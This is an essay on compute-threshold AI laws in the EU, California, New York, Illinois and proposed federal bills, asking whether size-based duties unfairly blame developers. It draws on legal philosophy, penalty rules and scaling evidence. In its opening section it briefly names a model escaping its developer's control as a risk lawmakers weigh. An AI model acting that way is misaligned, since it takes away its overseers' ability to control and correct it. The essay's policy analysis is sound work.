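# Whether scale-based presumptions of risk unfairly assign culpability to AI developers

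## The objection and the laws it targets

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law applies extra rules to an AI model's developer. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted such thresholds for the most capable general-purpose models, and bills in Congress would add a federal one. Critics object that these laws burden a company because its project is large, before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous or the company careless. The strongest version of this objection is that the laws use a number to assign culpability, which means blameworthiness for a wrongful act or failure.

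The number comes from the training run. An AI model consists mostly of numerical parameters, or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. At the start of a run the parameters are close to random. Software then feeds the model text, images or other data, measures how far its output falls from the target, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, over and over, for weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips. All of this is arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, and each addition or multiplication counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total. (FLOP per second, a similar-looking unit, measures a chip's speed.)

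The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's research center, describes two ways a developer can estimate the total. The first uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, with an allowance for idle capacity. The second uses the model's parameters, and a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. By that rule, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold of 10^25 and well below the American one of 10^26.

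Lawmakers care whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Nobody can reliably predict that from a plan for a training run. The EU's lawmakers acknowledged in *Recital 111* of the AI Act that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. Compute can be known much earlier. In *Recital 112*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the same lawmakers explained that training takes planning and developers must allocate chips up front, so they can tell before a run ends whether it will cross the compute threshold. California's legislature had similar concerns, and its statute, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, considering tests that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can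 verify.

Compute is thus a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for something hard to measure. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission called it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but kept it as the most suitable approach at present. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the thresholds and points out that the Biden administration chose 10^26 for a 2023 executive order when no model on the market had reached it.

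### The laws and bills

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one with "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it has them once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue with affiliates exceeds $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 with a memorandum faulting it for imposing broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March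 2026 closely aligned the act with California's law. According to the Center for Data Innovation, they removed a compute-cost floor of $100 million and the coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models that a developer trains on the outputs of a larger one. Davis Polk, a law firm, describes the final version as a two-tier law.

Illinois followed with an act signed on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Senate-engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definitions almost word for word and adds a yearly independent audit. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, notes that no other US jurisdiction requires such an audit and describes the three state laws as apparently coordinated. John Bailey's comparison of the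 three laws, *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), also groups them together, based on their shared focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Two federal proposals are also relevant. One is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose July 2026 text, since revised, combines the compute trigger with tests of revenue and AI spending. The other is a draft by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarizes the draft from a copy that Politico obtained. The compute figure comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

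| Law or bill | Status | Trigger | Main duties | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply from August 2025 | General-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk |
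| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | Foundation model above 10^26 operations; heavier tier above $500 million revenue | All: transparency report at release, incident reports within 15 days. Large: publish and follow a safety framework, summarize risk assessments | No rebuttal; an equivalent federal standard can replace incident reporting |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026, effective January 2027 | California's definition, with two tiers | Disclosure filings, published risk-management documents, incident reports within 72 hours | Equivalent federal standards can satisfy some duties |
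| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed July 2026, effective January 2027, many duties from 2028 | Above 10^26 operations; heavier tier above $500 million revenue | Much as in California, plus a yearly outside audit, fees, and incident reports within 72 hours | No rebuttal; an equivalent federal regime, audits included, can substitute |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Bill | Above 10^26 operations. Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Large: safety framework and yearly audit. Very large: also assessment by a licensed verifier | Regulator may raise the thresholds for everyone |
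| Anthropic's draft | Circulating in Congress, October 2026 | Reportedly above 10^25 FLOP | Periodic outside evaluation; evaluators report grave risks within 72 hours | The government needs a federal judge's order to block a release |

A presumption is a legal rule that treats one fact as established once someone shows another, and the affected party may overturn a rebuttable presumption with evidence. The European rule is rebuttable. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a provider whose model meets the condition may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model does not present systemic risks. If the arguments fail, the classification stands. A developer whose model crosses 10^25 therefore bears the burden of proof.

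The American laws have a different structure. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the statute gives developers no procedure for avoiding coverage by showing that their model is harmless. The Illinois text has no such procedure either, and the same reading should hold in New York, which adopted California's definition. These are scope rules, which determine whom the law covers regardless of whether a particular model is dangerous. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let developers satisfy certain duties through equivalent federal standards, but this only changes which rules developers follow and does not exempt those whose models are safe.

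Officials can change the threshold itself. California's yearly review may lead to a recommendation for a new definition. The FRONTIER Act would go further by directing a Commerce Department official to set thresholds that cover the developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and exclude the rest. Both mechanisms correct the rule for a whole class of developers without giving any individual developer a hearing. "Presumption of risk" therefore describes the American laws only loosely, because the legislature inferred danger from size once, when it wrote the definition, and no later official has to repeat that inference.

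### What the critics have said

The dispute took its present form in 2024 over California's SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required their developers to write a safety protocol, build in a way to shut the model down, and take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. It would also have allowed the state's attorney general to sue. The final draft dropped an exemption that earlier drafts had offered for models without hazardous capabilities.

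Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that August that the bill would "unduly punish" developers, because they cannot foresee every use others will make of a model. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, compared it to holding the maker of an electric motor liable for a bomb someone builds with it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, but raised a different objection. He argued in his veto message that the bill could give the public false security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialized models turned out to be as dangerous or more so. It would also have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone had deployed it in a risky setting.

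Exactly a year later, California enacted SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped most of the liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted developer liability among the most controversial parts of SB 1047 and observed that later state bills shifted toward transparency. This suggests that much of the anger in 2024 was about the legal consequences of crossing the threshold, and less about the use of a threshold, although Newsom's message attacks both.

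On October 17, 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft. In a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced, he wrote that the draft contained ideas that might be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. Because he grants that special duties for the real frontier could be acceptable, his complaint is about over-inclusion (covering harmless cases), not the use of size as a trigger. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that a year earlier, as the White House's AI czar, he accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve an incumbent. That accusation might explain why a developer far above every threshold would draft one, but it has no bearing on whether the threshold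 is fair to the firms just above it.

None of these critics sets out the whole argument that size becomes guilt, though Li's word "punish" comes closest. A full reconstruction would run as follows. Before the state singles out a company for a burden on grounds of danger, it owes some evidence that the company's model is dangerous or that its conduct has fallen short. Training compute measures how much arithmetic the company did. A law that imposes the burden because of the arithmetic alone treats danger or fault as already shown, and under a scope rule the company cannot even contest the point. The company is like a party that has lost a case nobody brought. The premise about what the state owes and the comparison with a lost case are a reconstruction, and the argument's moral force depends mostly on them. The argument also combines four complaints that can succeed or fail independently.

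### Four complaints

*The laws cover harmless developers.* Maldonado calls over-inclusion "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. A projection by the research group Epoch AI supports her concern. The group expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold meant for a handful of systems would then cover a couple of hundred, and a 10^25 threshold would cover even more. This growth doesn't mean the added models will be harmless, since a model that trails the frontier in 2030 may be far more capable than anything lawmakers were considering in 2023. Size is also not the only criterion. The laws cover only general-purpose models, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude, for instance, a system that can only play chess or model the weather, however much compute went into it. In the states, the $500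 million tier exempts a startup from the safety framework and the audit, though the startup must still provide a transparency report and incident reports.

Li and Ng complained that developers would have to answer for other people's acts. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make a related constitutional argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They argue that states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the national market in AI to Congress. The newer California and Illinois statutes give the complaint some basis, because their definitions of catastrophic risk include a model's expert-level help in creating a chemical or biological weapon, and the person who creates the weapon will usually be a user. But both laws penalize developers for their own omissions, such as failing to publish a document or report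 an incident, and the Illinois law expressly creates no private right to sue. The complaint is much stronger against a bill with SB 1047's liability provisions than against either of these laws.

*The burden comes before the evidence.* SB 53 applies to anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and the EU's two-week deadline can start running as soon as a provider knows that it will cross the threshold. There may be no finished model to test by then. In August 2026, Sacks raised a related objection to pre-release testing, quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), that models would sit in long queues for approval while China's did not. Fortune's columnist replied that plenty of regulated trades stay competitive, which answers the economic worry but not the moral one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie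 Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, offers a better answer. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad policy if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 responds by making developers produce the evidence. On that account, the law deliberately imposes the burden first, because the burden consists largely of gathering and disclosing evidence. This defense is weaker for measures that restrict what a developer may do, such as a power to block a release.

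*Careful developers get the same treatment as careless ones.* This too is a reconstruction, since no critic named here puts it this way, but the statutes give grounds for it. California's legislature declared in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. It still wrote one rule for all of them. In Illinois, a large developer with a spotless record will pay for the same yearly audit, and the same kind of share in the state's administrative costs, as a rival that cuts corners. Compute cannot distinguish the two because it measures the size of a project, not how carefully the developer ran it. The added burden is smaller where a duty only requires what careful firms already do. California, for example, accepts an existing system card, the document many developers publish with a new model,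 if it contains the required information. The audit is harder to defend in this way, because a firm has to pay for it however good its existing practice is.

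## What crossing a compute threshold assigns

In California, a company that starts a training run that will pass 10^26 operations takes on duties to provide a transparency report when it releases the model and to report any critical safety incident. Starting the run does not mean the company has lost a lawsuit, paid a fine or acquired a record of wrongdoing. The claim that the threshold makes the company culpable must therefore also assume that imposing a duty on someone is a way of blaming them.

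### Duty, liability and blame

The standard distinctions for examining that premise come from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), he described a ship's captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship. Hart distinguished four senses in which the captain was responsible. He had role-responsibility because, as captain, he was in charge of his passengers' safety. He had causal-responsibility because his drinking led to the wreck. The captain blamed winter storms, which can also be responsible in this sense. He had capacity-responsibility because doctors found him able to control his conduct. He had liability-responsibility because courts convicted him and made him pay for the losses. Hart treated moral blameworthiness as the counterpart of legal liability.

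A compute threshold assigns role-responsibility, meaning the duties that come with a role. A ship's captain takes on such duties when he assumes command, and his appointment does not imply that he has done anything wrong. A developer, unlike a captain, accepts no office and only buys computing time. But it chooses the size of its training run and can learn beforehand which duties come with that size, much as a driver takes on a driver's duties by choosing to drive.

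Gary Watson's *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996) helps show what blame would add. For Watson, conduct is attributable to an agent when it expresses the agent's own ends and values, so that others can call the agent cowardly or careless because of it. An agent is accountable when others may demand certain conduct and impose sanctions if they don't get it. Watson argued that accountability raises questions of fairness that a judgment of character alone does not, because sanctions are burdens and people should have a fair chance to avoid them.

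A large training run is the developer's own deliberate act, but the amount of computation it uses does not show carelessness or indifference to the public. Crossing the threshold is therefore no basis for judging the developer's character. (Watson was writing about persons. If only a company's managers have values, and the company itself has none, crossing the threshold shows even less.) It does make the developer accountable for meeting certain demands, and Watson's point about fairness matters here. A company can avoid sanctions by filing its reports on time, but it can avoid the duties themselves only by training a smaller model, which is hardly an option for a firm trying to compete at the frontier. Critics can reasonably complain that this burden is unavoidable, but that complaint does not depend on anyone having blamed the company.

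In *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965), Joel Feinberg argued that punishment combines hard treatment, such as prison or the loss of money, with an authoritative expression of resentment and disapproval. He called parking tickets and a referee's penalty for offside mere penalties because they involve hard treatment without the disapproval. On this account, how heavy a burden a measure imposes does not determine whether it condemns anyone. A company may owe far more in tax than it would for a criminal fine without being condemned for owing it.

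### From notification to conviction

These distinctions make it possible to arrange the legal consequences by how much blame they carry.

| Consequence | What must happen first | Does the state blame anyone? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying a regulator | A run crosses the threshold or will cross it | No | EU AI Act |
| Testing and reporting | The same, plus high revenue or spending for the heavier American duties | No | EU AI Act; California, New York and Illinois laws; FRONTIER Act; Anthropic's draft |
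| Carrying a burden of proof | A provider disputes its classification, or an employee brings evidence of retaliation | No | EU AI Act (classification); California (retaliation) |
| Owing compensation without fault | A model causes harm | No | None of the enacted threshold laws |
| Paying a penalty for breach | A developer breaks a duty | Yes, mildly, for the breach | EU AI Act; California, New York and Illinois laws |
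| Criminal conviction | A prosecutor proves a crime | Yes | None of the enacted threshold laws |

Notification, testing and reporting are role-responsibilities in Hart's sense. They can be expensive, as a yearly audit is, but a company that fulfills them incurs no official disapproval.

A provider that contests the EU's "systemic risk" classification bears the burden of proof. This looks more like the assignment of culpability that critics describe, because people associate the burden of proof with trials, but the dispute is about the model rather than the provider's conduct. A provider that loses has to carry out the safety duties but faces no penalty for losing. A reversed burden is much more worrying when a conviction may follow, as with some regulatory offenses.

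California also reverses a burden of proof in retaliation lawsuits. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, an employee who sues must first show that a protected report of danger more likely than not contributed to the employer's action. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This standard is demanding, and the proceeding does concern wrongdoing. Compute determines which employers the rule covers, but the burden shifts only after the employee has made the required showing about a particular dismissal or demotion.

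Strict liability requires a defendant to pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. A court that imposes it finds that the defendant's activity caused the harm, not that the defendant behaved badly. None of the enacted threshold laws imposes strict liability, though Illinois considered something close. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, describes a bill, SB 3261, that would have made AI developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, and mentions no need to prove fault. That bill became SB 315, the Illinois audit law, which gives victims no right to sue. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency enforce the law, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

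*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission may now block a model's access to the European market. Anthropic's draft would let the US government stop a release if a federal judge agreed. Either measure could cost a developer more than any fine, but neither has to involve blame. Similarly, a health officer who quarantines a traveler usually thinks the traveler has done nothing wrong, but still needs good evidence of infection because the traveler will lose two weeks of freedom. A measure that blames nobody can still be unfair, and a regulator needs much better evidence of danger to keep a product off the market than to require a developer to fill in a form.

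### What the fines punish

Of these laws, the EU's AI Act sets the largest penalties for developers. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

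Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider "intentionally or negligently" infringed the Act, withheld or misstated information the Commission requested, refused access to a model for evaluation, or failed to carry out a measure the Commission had asked for. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. It must also consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

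Training compute is not on that list. The article applies to providers of all general-purpose models, including those trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations, so a small provider can also be fined for ignoring a request for information. Compute matters at an earlier stage, because crossing the threshold adds duties that a provider might then break. If two companies each train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and only one negligently skips the required risk assessment, only that company has committed an infringement, even though both used the same amount of compute.

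Article 101 may turn out to require only a fairly low degree of fault. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that fines under the EU's data protection regulation also require intention or negligence, and that a company meets this condition if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it actually knew. If the Court reads the AI Act the same way, a fined provider will deserve blame for neglecting its legal obligations, which is much less serious than recklessness with the public's safety.

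A stronger objection to the fines is that they can weigh more heavily on small companies. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. For a startup with €30 million in turnover, that is half a year's revenue. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and presumably would not ask for that much over a late form, but the startup is still exposed to a fine that large.

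California's penalties are smaller and depend less on fault. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. They apply when a company fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own safety framework. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), which lists the reduction among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

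California's penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, so compute alone does not expose a company to its fines. A startup with less revenue that crosses 10^26 operations and fails to publish its transparency report faces no penalty under this section.

Unlike Article 101, the California section does not mention intention or negligence. It excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, and the deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the company discovers it. Apart from these exceptions, a careful company that misses a deadline through bad luck has still violated the statute. This is the closest any of the enacted laws comes to penalizing the blameless. Even so, the violation is a missed deadline, and the penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue of even the smallest company it can apply to, so it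 looks more like one of Feinberg's parking tickets than a condemnation.

Fining developers for breaching a duty, rather than for the size of their models, does not by itself make the fines fair. Suppose a city required only left-handed residents to register with the police and fined those who didn't. Each fine would punish a failure to register, but the scheme would still be outrageous, because left-handedness gives the police no reason to want anyone's name. If training compute were equally irrelevant to danger, fines for breaching compute-based duties would also be unjust. If compute is a reasonable guide to which models need checking, they are ordinary regulatory fines. The fines are therefore only as justified as the duties, and that depends mostly on how well compute predicts risk.

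### The Illinois bill that rewarded size

Size can also bring a legal advantage. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, filed in February 2026, would have protected developers from lawsuits if they crossed a threshold almost identical to the one in the other American laws.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a compute cost above $100 million. The developer of such a model would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be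 a crime if a person did it.

In return, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a transparency report. It could instead agree to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, or sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. It could skip the publication conditions if it didn't reasonably foresee that a model's capabilities or risks would differ materially from those of a model it had already evaluated.

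Strangely, the larger developer would have been harder to hold liable for the same mistake. Two companies could each carelessly enable a biological attack that injures 100 people. If the first had trained its model with 9 × 10^25 operations for $90 million, its victims could have sued for negligence (harm caused by failing to take reasonable care) under the ordinary rules. If the second had used twice the compute and money and published the required documents, its victims would have had to prove recklessness or intent. The shield also depended on the scale of the disaster. If the second company's mistake had injured 99 people and done little property damage, it would not have caused "critical harm", and the victims could have sued for negligence.

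OpenAI testified in support of the bill, with Caitlin Niedermeyer warning against inconsistent state rules. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), a company spokesperson said the bill focused on serious harm from the most advanced systems while still giving people and businesses access to the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill and told Fortune that transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

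The legal experts Munis interviewed were unimpressed. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that intent or recklessness is not a common standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, which are typically liable regardless of fault. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it offered near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

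In May, OpenAI withdrew its support for the bill's liability safe harbor. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony in which Niedermeyer said that the company did not support the provision, had been silent about it, and had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety. This is a little hard to accept, since the safe harbor was the bill's main operative provision and the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". The legislative history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records three extensions of the committee deadline and no vote. On May 22, the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315.

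SB 3444, which failed, would have made a threshold of 10^26 operations a requirement for a liability shield, so crossing such a threshold is not in itself an accusation. The threshold only defines a group of developers, and the legislature decides how to treat them. Unlike strict liability, which can make developers pay for harm that wasn't their fault, the bill would have excused a developer from paying even if its carelessness had helped someone kill 100 people. That developer would have been culpable by any ordinary moral standard. People who want legal consequences to match fault have at least as much reason to object to that exemption as to a reporting duty.

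### Stigma and later lawsuits

Critics could argue that the formal position is incomplete, because an official label can damage a company's reputation and a duty that implies no fault when imposed can later help a plaintiff prove fault. This argument is stronger than the claim that duties are punishments.

Feinberg's theory gives some support to the point about labels, because he thought that condemnation works through public symbols. On that view, a legislature cannot make a measure harmless just by declaring that it intends no condemnation. "General-purpose AI model with systemic risk" is an unflattering description, and the AI Act directs the Commission to publish a list of the models that fit it. A hospital choosing between two suppliers might well prefer the one whose model isn't on the list.

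The EU's "systemic risk" label is a weak form of condemnation because it applies to a model and its criteria describe the model's power and reach. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria for designating additional models, so a provider's model could receive the label because it is popular. The American term, "frontier developer", is closer to praise. California's legislature also worded its findings carefully, expressing concern that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks "unless they are developed with careful diligence and reasonable precaution". It added that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might become dangerous later.

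The US constitutional test for official stigma doesn't bind the EU, but it works well as a rough standard here. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor outlets forbidding sales to a named woman because of her drinking, without giving her a hearing. The Supreme Court held the procedure unconstitutional. Five years later, in *Paul v. Davis*, it rejected the claim of a man whose photograph the police had circulated on a flyer of "active shoplifters", because damage to reputation was not enough without a change in legal status. The European label changes a provider's legal status and may hurt its reputation, so by this standard the provider should get a hearing, which the Act's rebuttal procedure provides. The American laws have no equivalent procedure, but their label is much milder.

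The companies' own behavior is some evidence against a serious stigma. Anthropic supported SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI openly endorsed the Illinois audit law before the legislature passed it (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Companies that felt branded as wrongdoers would probably not ask for more regulation of this kind. But these are the largest developers, which can afford the compliance work and may even welcome official confirmation that they are at the frontier. Two industry associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed SB 53. The label is most likely to hurt little-known firms just over the European threshold, and lost customers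 or higher insurance premiums at those firms would be evidence that it does.

The point about later lawsuits rests on an established doctrine called negligence per se. In many American states, a person who breaks a safety statute without an excuse is automatically negligent if the breach causes the kind of accident the statute was meant to prevent and harms someone it was meant to protect. In California, section 669 of the Evidence Code creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it acted as a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have. In Illinois, the breach is evidence of negligence that a jury may weigh. SB 53 leaves these rules in place because its duties, according to AGORA's copy of the text, add to those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

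Suppose a large developer promises in its published framework to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons, but skips the test for one model, and an attacker uses that model to make a pathogen. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so the victims could point to a statutory breach closely connected to their injuries. They would still have to persuade a court that the statute protects people like them and that the test would have prevented the attack. If the company's only breach had been publishing its transparency report a week late, that breach would not help the victims, because publishing on time would not have prevented the attack.

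The number of operations does not prove negligence in either case. The victims must show that the company broke a duty, which they cannot do if it kept its promises. The doctrine does, however, treat companies differently by size. A developer with $400 million in revenue has no duty under SB 53 to write a framework, so if it skipped the same test, its victims would have to prove negligence without help from the statute. A cautious lawyer might also advise a larger company to promise less in its framework, because each promise adds another way to break the law.

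Crossing the threshold could also help a plaintiff prove negligence, which usually requires that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. The plaintiff might argue that a frontier developer had notice because the legislature had passed a law about catastrophic risks from this class of models. SB 53's findings would support this argument, since they call for due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is the closest that compute itself comes to counting against a developer in court. The argument probably wouldn't add much, because a large developer has to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, and these would be far better evidence of what it foresaw than the size of its training run.

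## Inferring one developer's risk from training compute

A law that gives a developer safety duties because of how much compute it used to train a model relies on a chain of inferences. More compute makes a model more capable in general. A generally more capable model is more likely to have dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design a pathogen or breaking into computer networks. A model with dangerous capabilities puts other people at greater risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe nearly the same chain, in which compute correlates with loss (the model's prediction error), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. They defend compute thresholds, but because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute only "a very crude proxy for risk".

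Uncertainty compounds over the three steps from training compute to risk. Suppose the correlation at each step is 0.8, an invented figure that would be high. If the relationships are linear and each stage depends only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Differences in compute would then account for only about a quarter of the differences in risk.

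### More compute, more general capability

The first inference has the best evidence. A language model's prediction error falls predictably as its training compute rises, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Lower error usually brings better performance on practical tasks. But on some tasks, performance has worsened as models grew before improving again, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

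*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measures how much of a model's performance compute explains. It compares the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its regression separates the effect of compute from the effects of progress shared across the field, the developer's own techniques, and factors peculiar to the model. With release period and developer held constant, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%.

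Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but only about a third of the differences across all 809 models. Both can be true because the best model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best one at the start, a difference that far outweighed other factors. Among models of similar size, other factors matter more. After adjusting for developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th.

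By comparison, the American thresholds are only ten times the European one. If the same spread holds at the frontier, an efficient model trained with 10^25 operations could match an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10^26. Compute is therefore good for telling very large models from small ones but bad for telling apart models just above and just below a threshold. For example, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, assessments did not show it to be markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller.

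Better algorithms also lower the compute needed for a given level of capability. Among major developers, the smallest training run that reached a modest 15% on MMLU-Pro (corrected for guessing) shrank 50-fold in about two years. With smaller developers included, it shrank nearly 8,000-fold. A fixed threshold will therefore miss more and more models that are as capable as the ones it originally covered. Small developers won't necessarily catch up with the frontier, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that, in experiments, most innovations gave small gains at any scale, less than tenfold in total. It concludes that much past progress may have depended on growing compute, and so favored the developers with the most compute.

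A developer can also gain capability by distilling a stronger model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways to get comparable performance from much less computation and stay below a threshold. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act partly addresses the problem by counting computation spent on generating synthetic data. An industry submission to the Commission, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked it to drop that requirement on the grounds that developers cannot isolate the compute used to generate the portion of the data they end up using.

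Models below the thresholds can come close to the frontier. Epoch AI (2026) cites DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), as closing in on American models released only months earlier. R1 is built on V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek's technical report. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

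Some open-weight models are above the European threshold. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. But if open-weight developers stay only months behind closed ones, a dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model may soon appear in a model that anyone can download, sometimes one that no threshold covers.

### Extra computation at use

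Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer a question. A model can work through a long chain of reasoning, or produce many candidate answers and select the best, and both cost more computation per answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for converting this inference compute into training compute, with both measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

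effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

If a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, is given 10,000 times its usual inference compute, it should perform roughly like one trained with 10^26.8 operations, which is well above the American threshold. This is because four orders of magnitude of inference compute are worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of training compute. Ord thought that OpenAI's deep research tool might already outperform a system trained with 10^26 operations while technically remaining below that figure.

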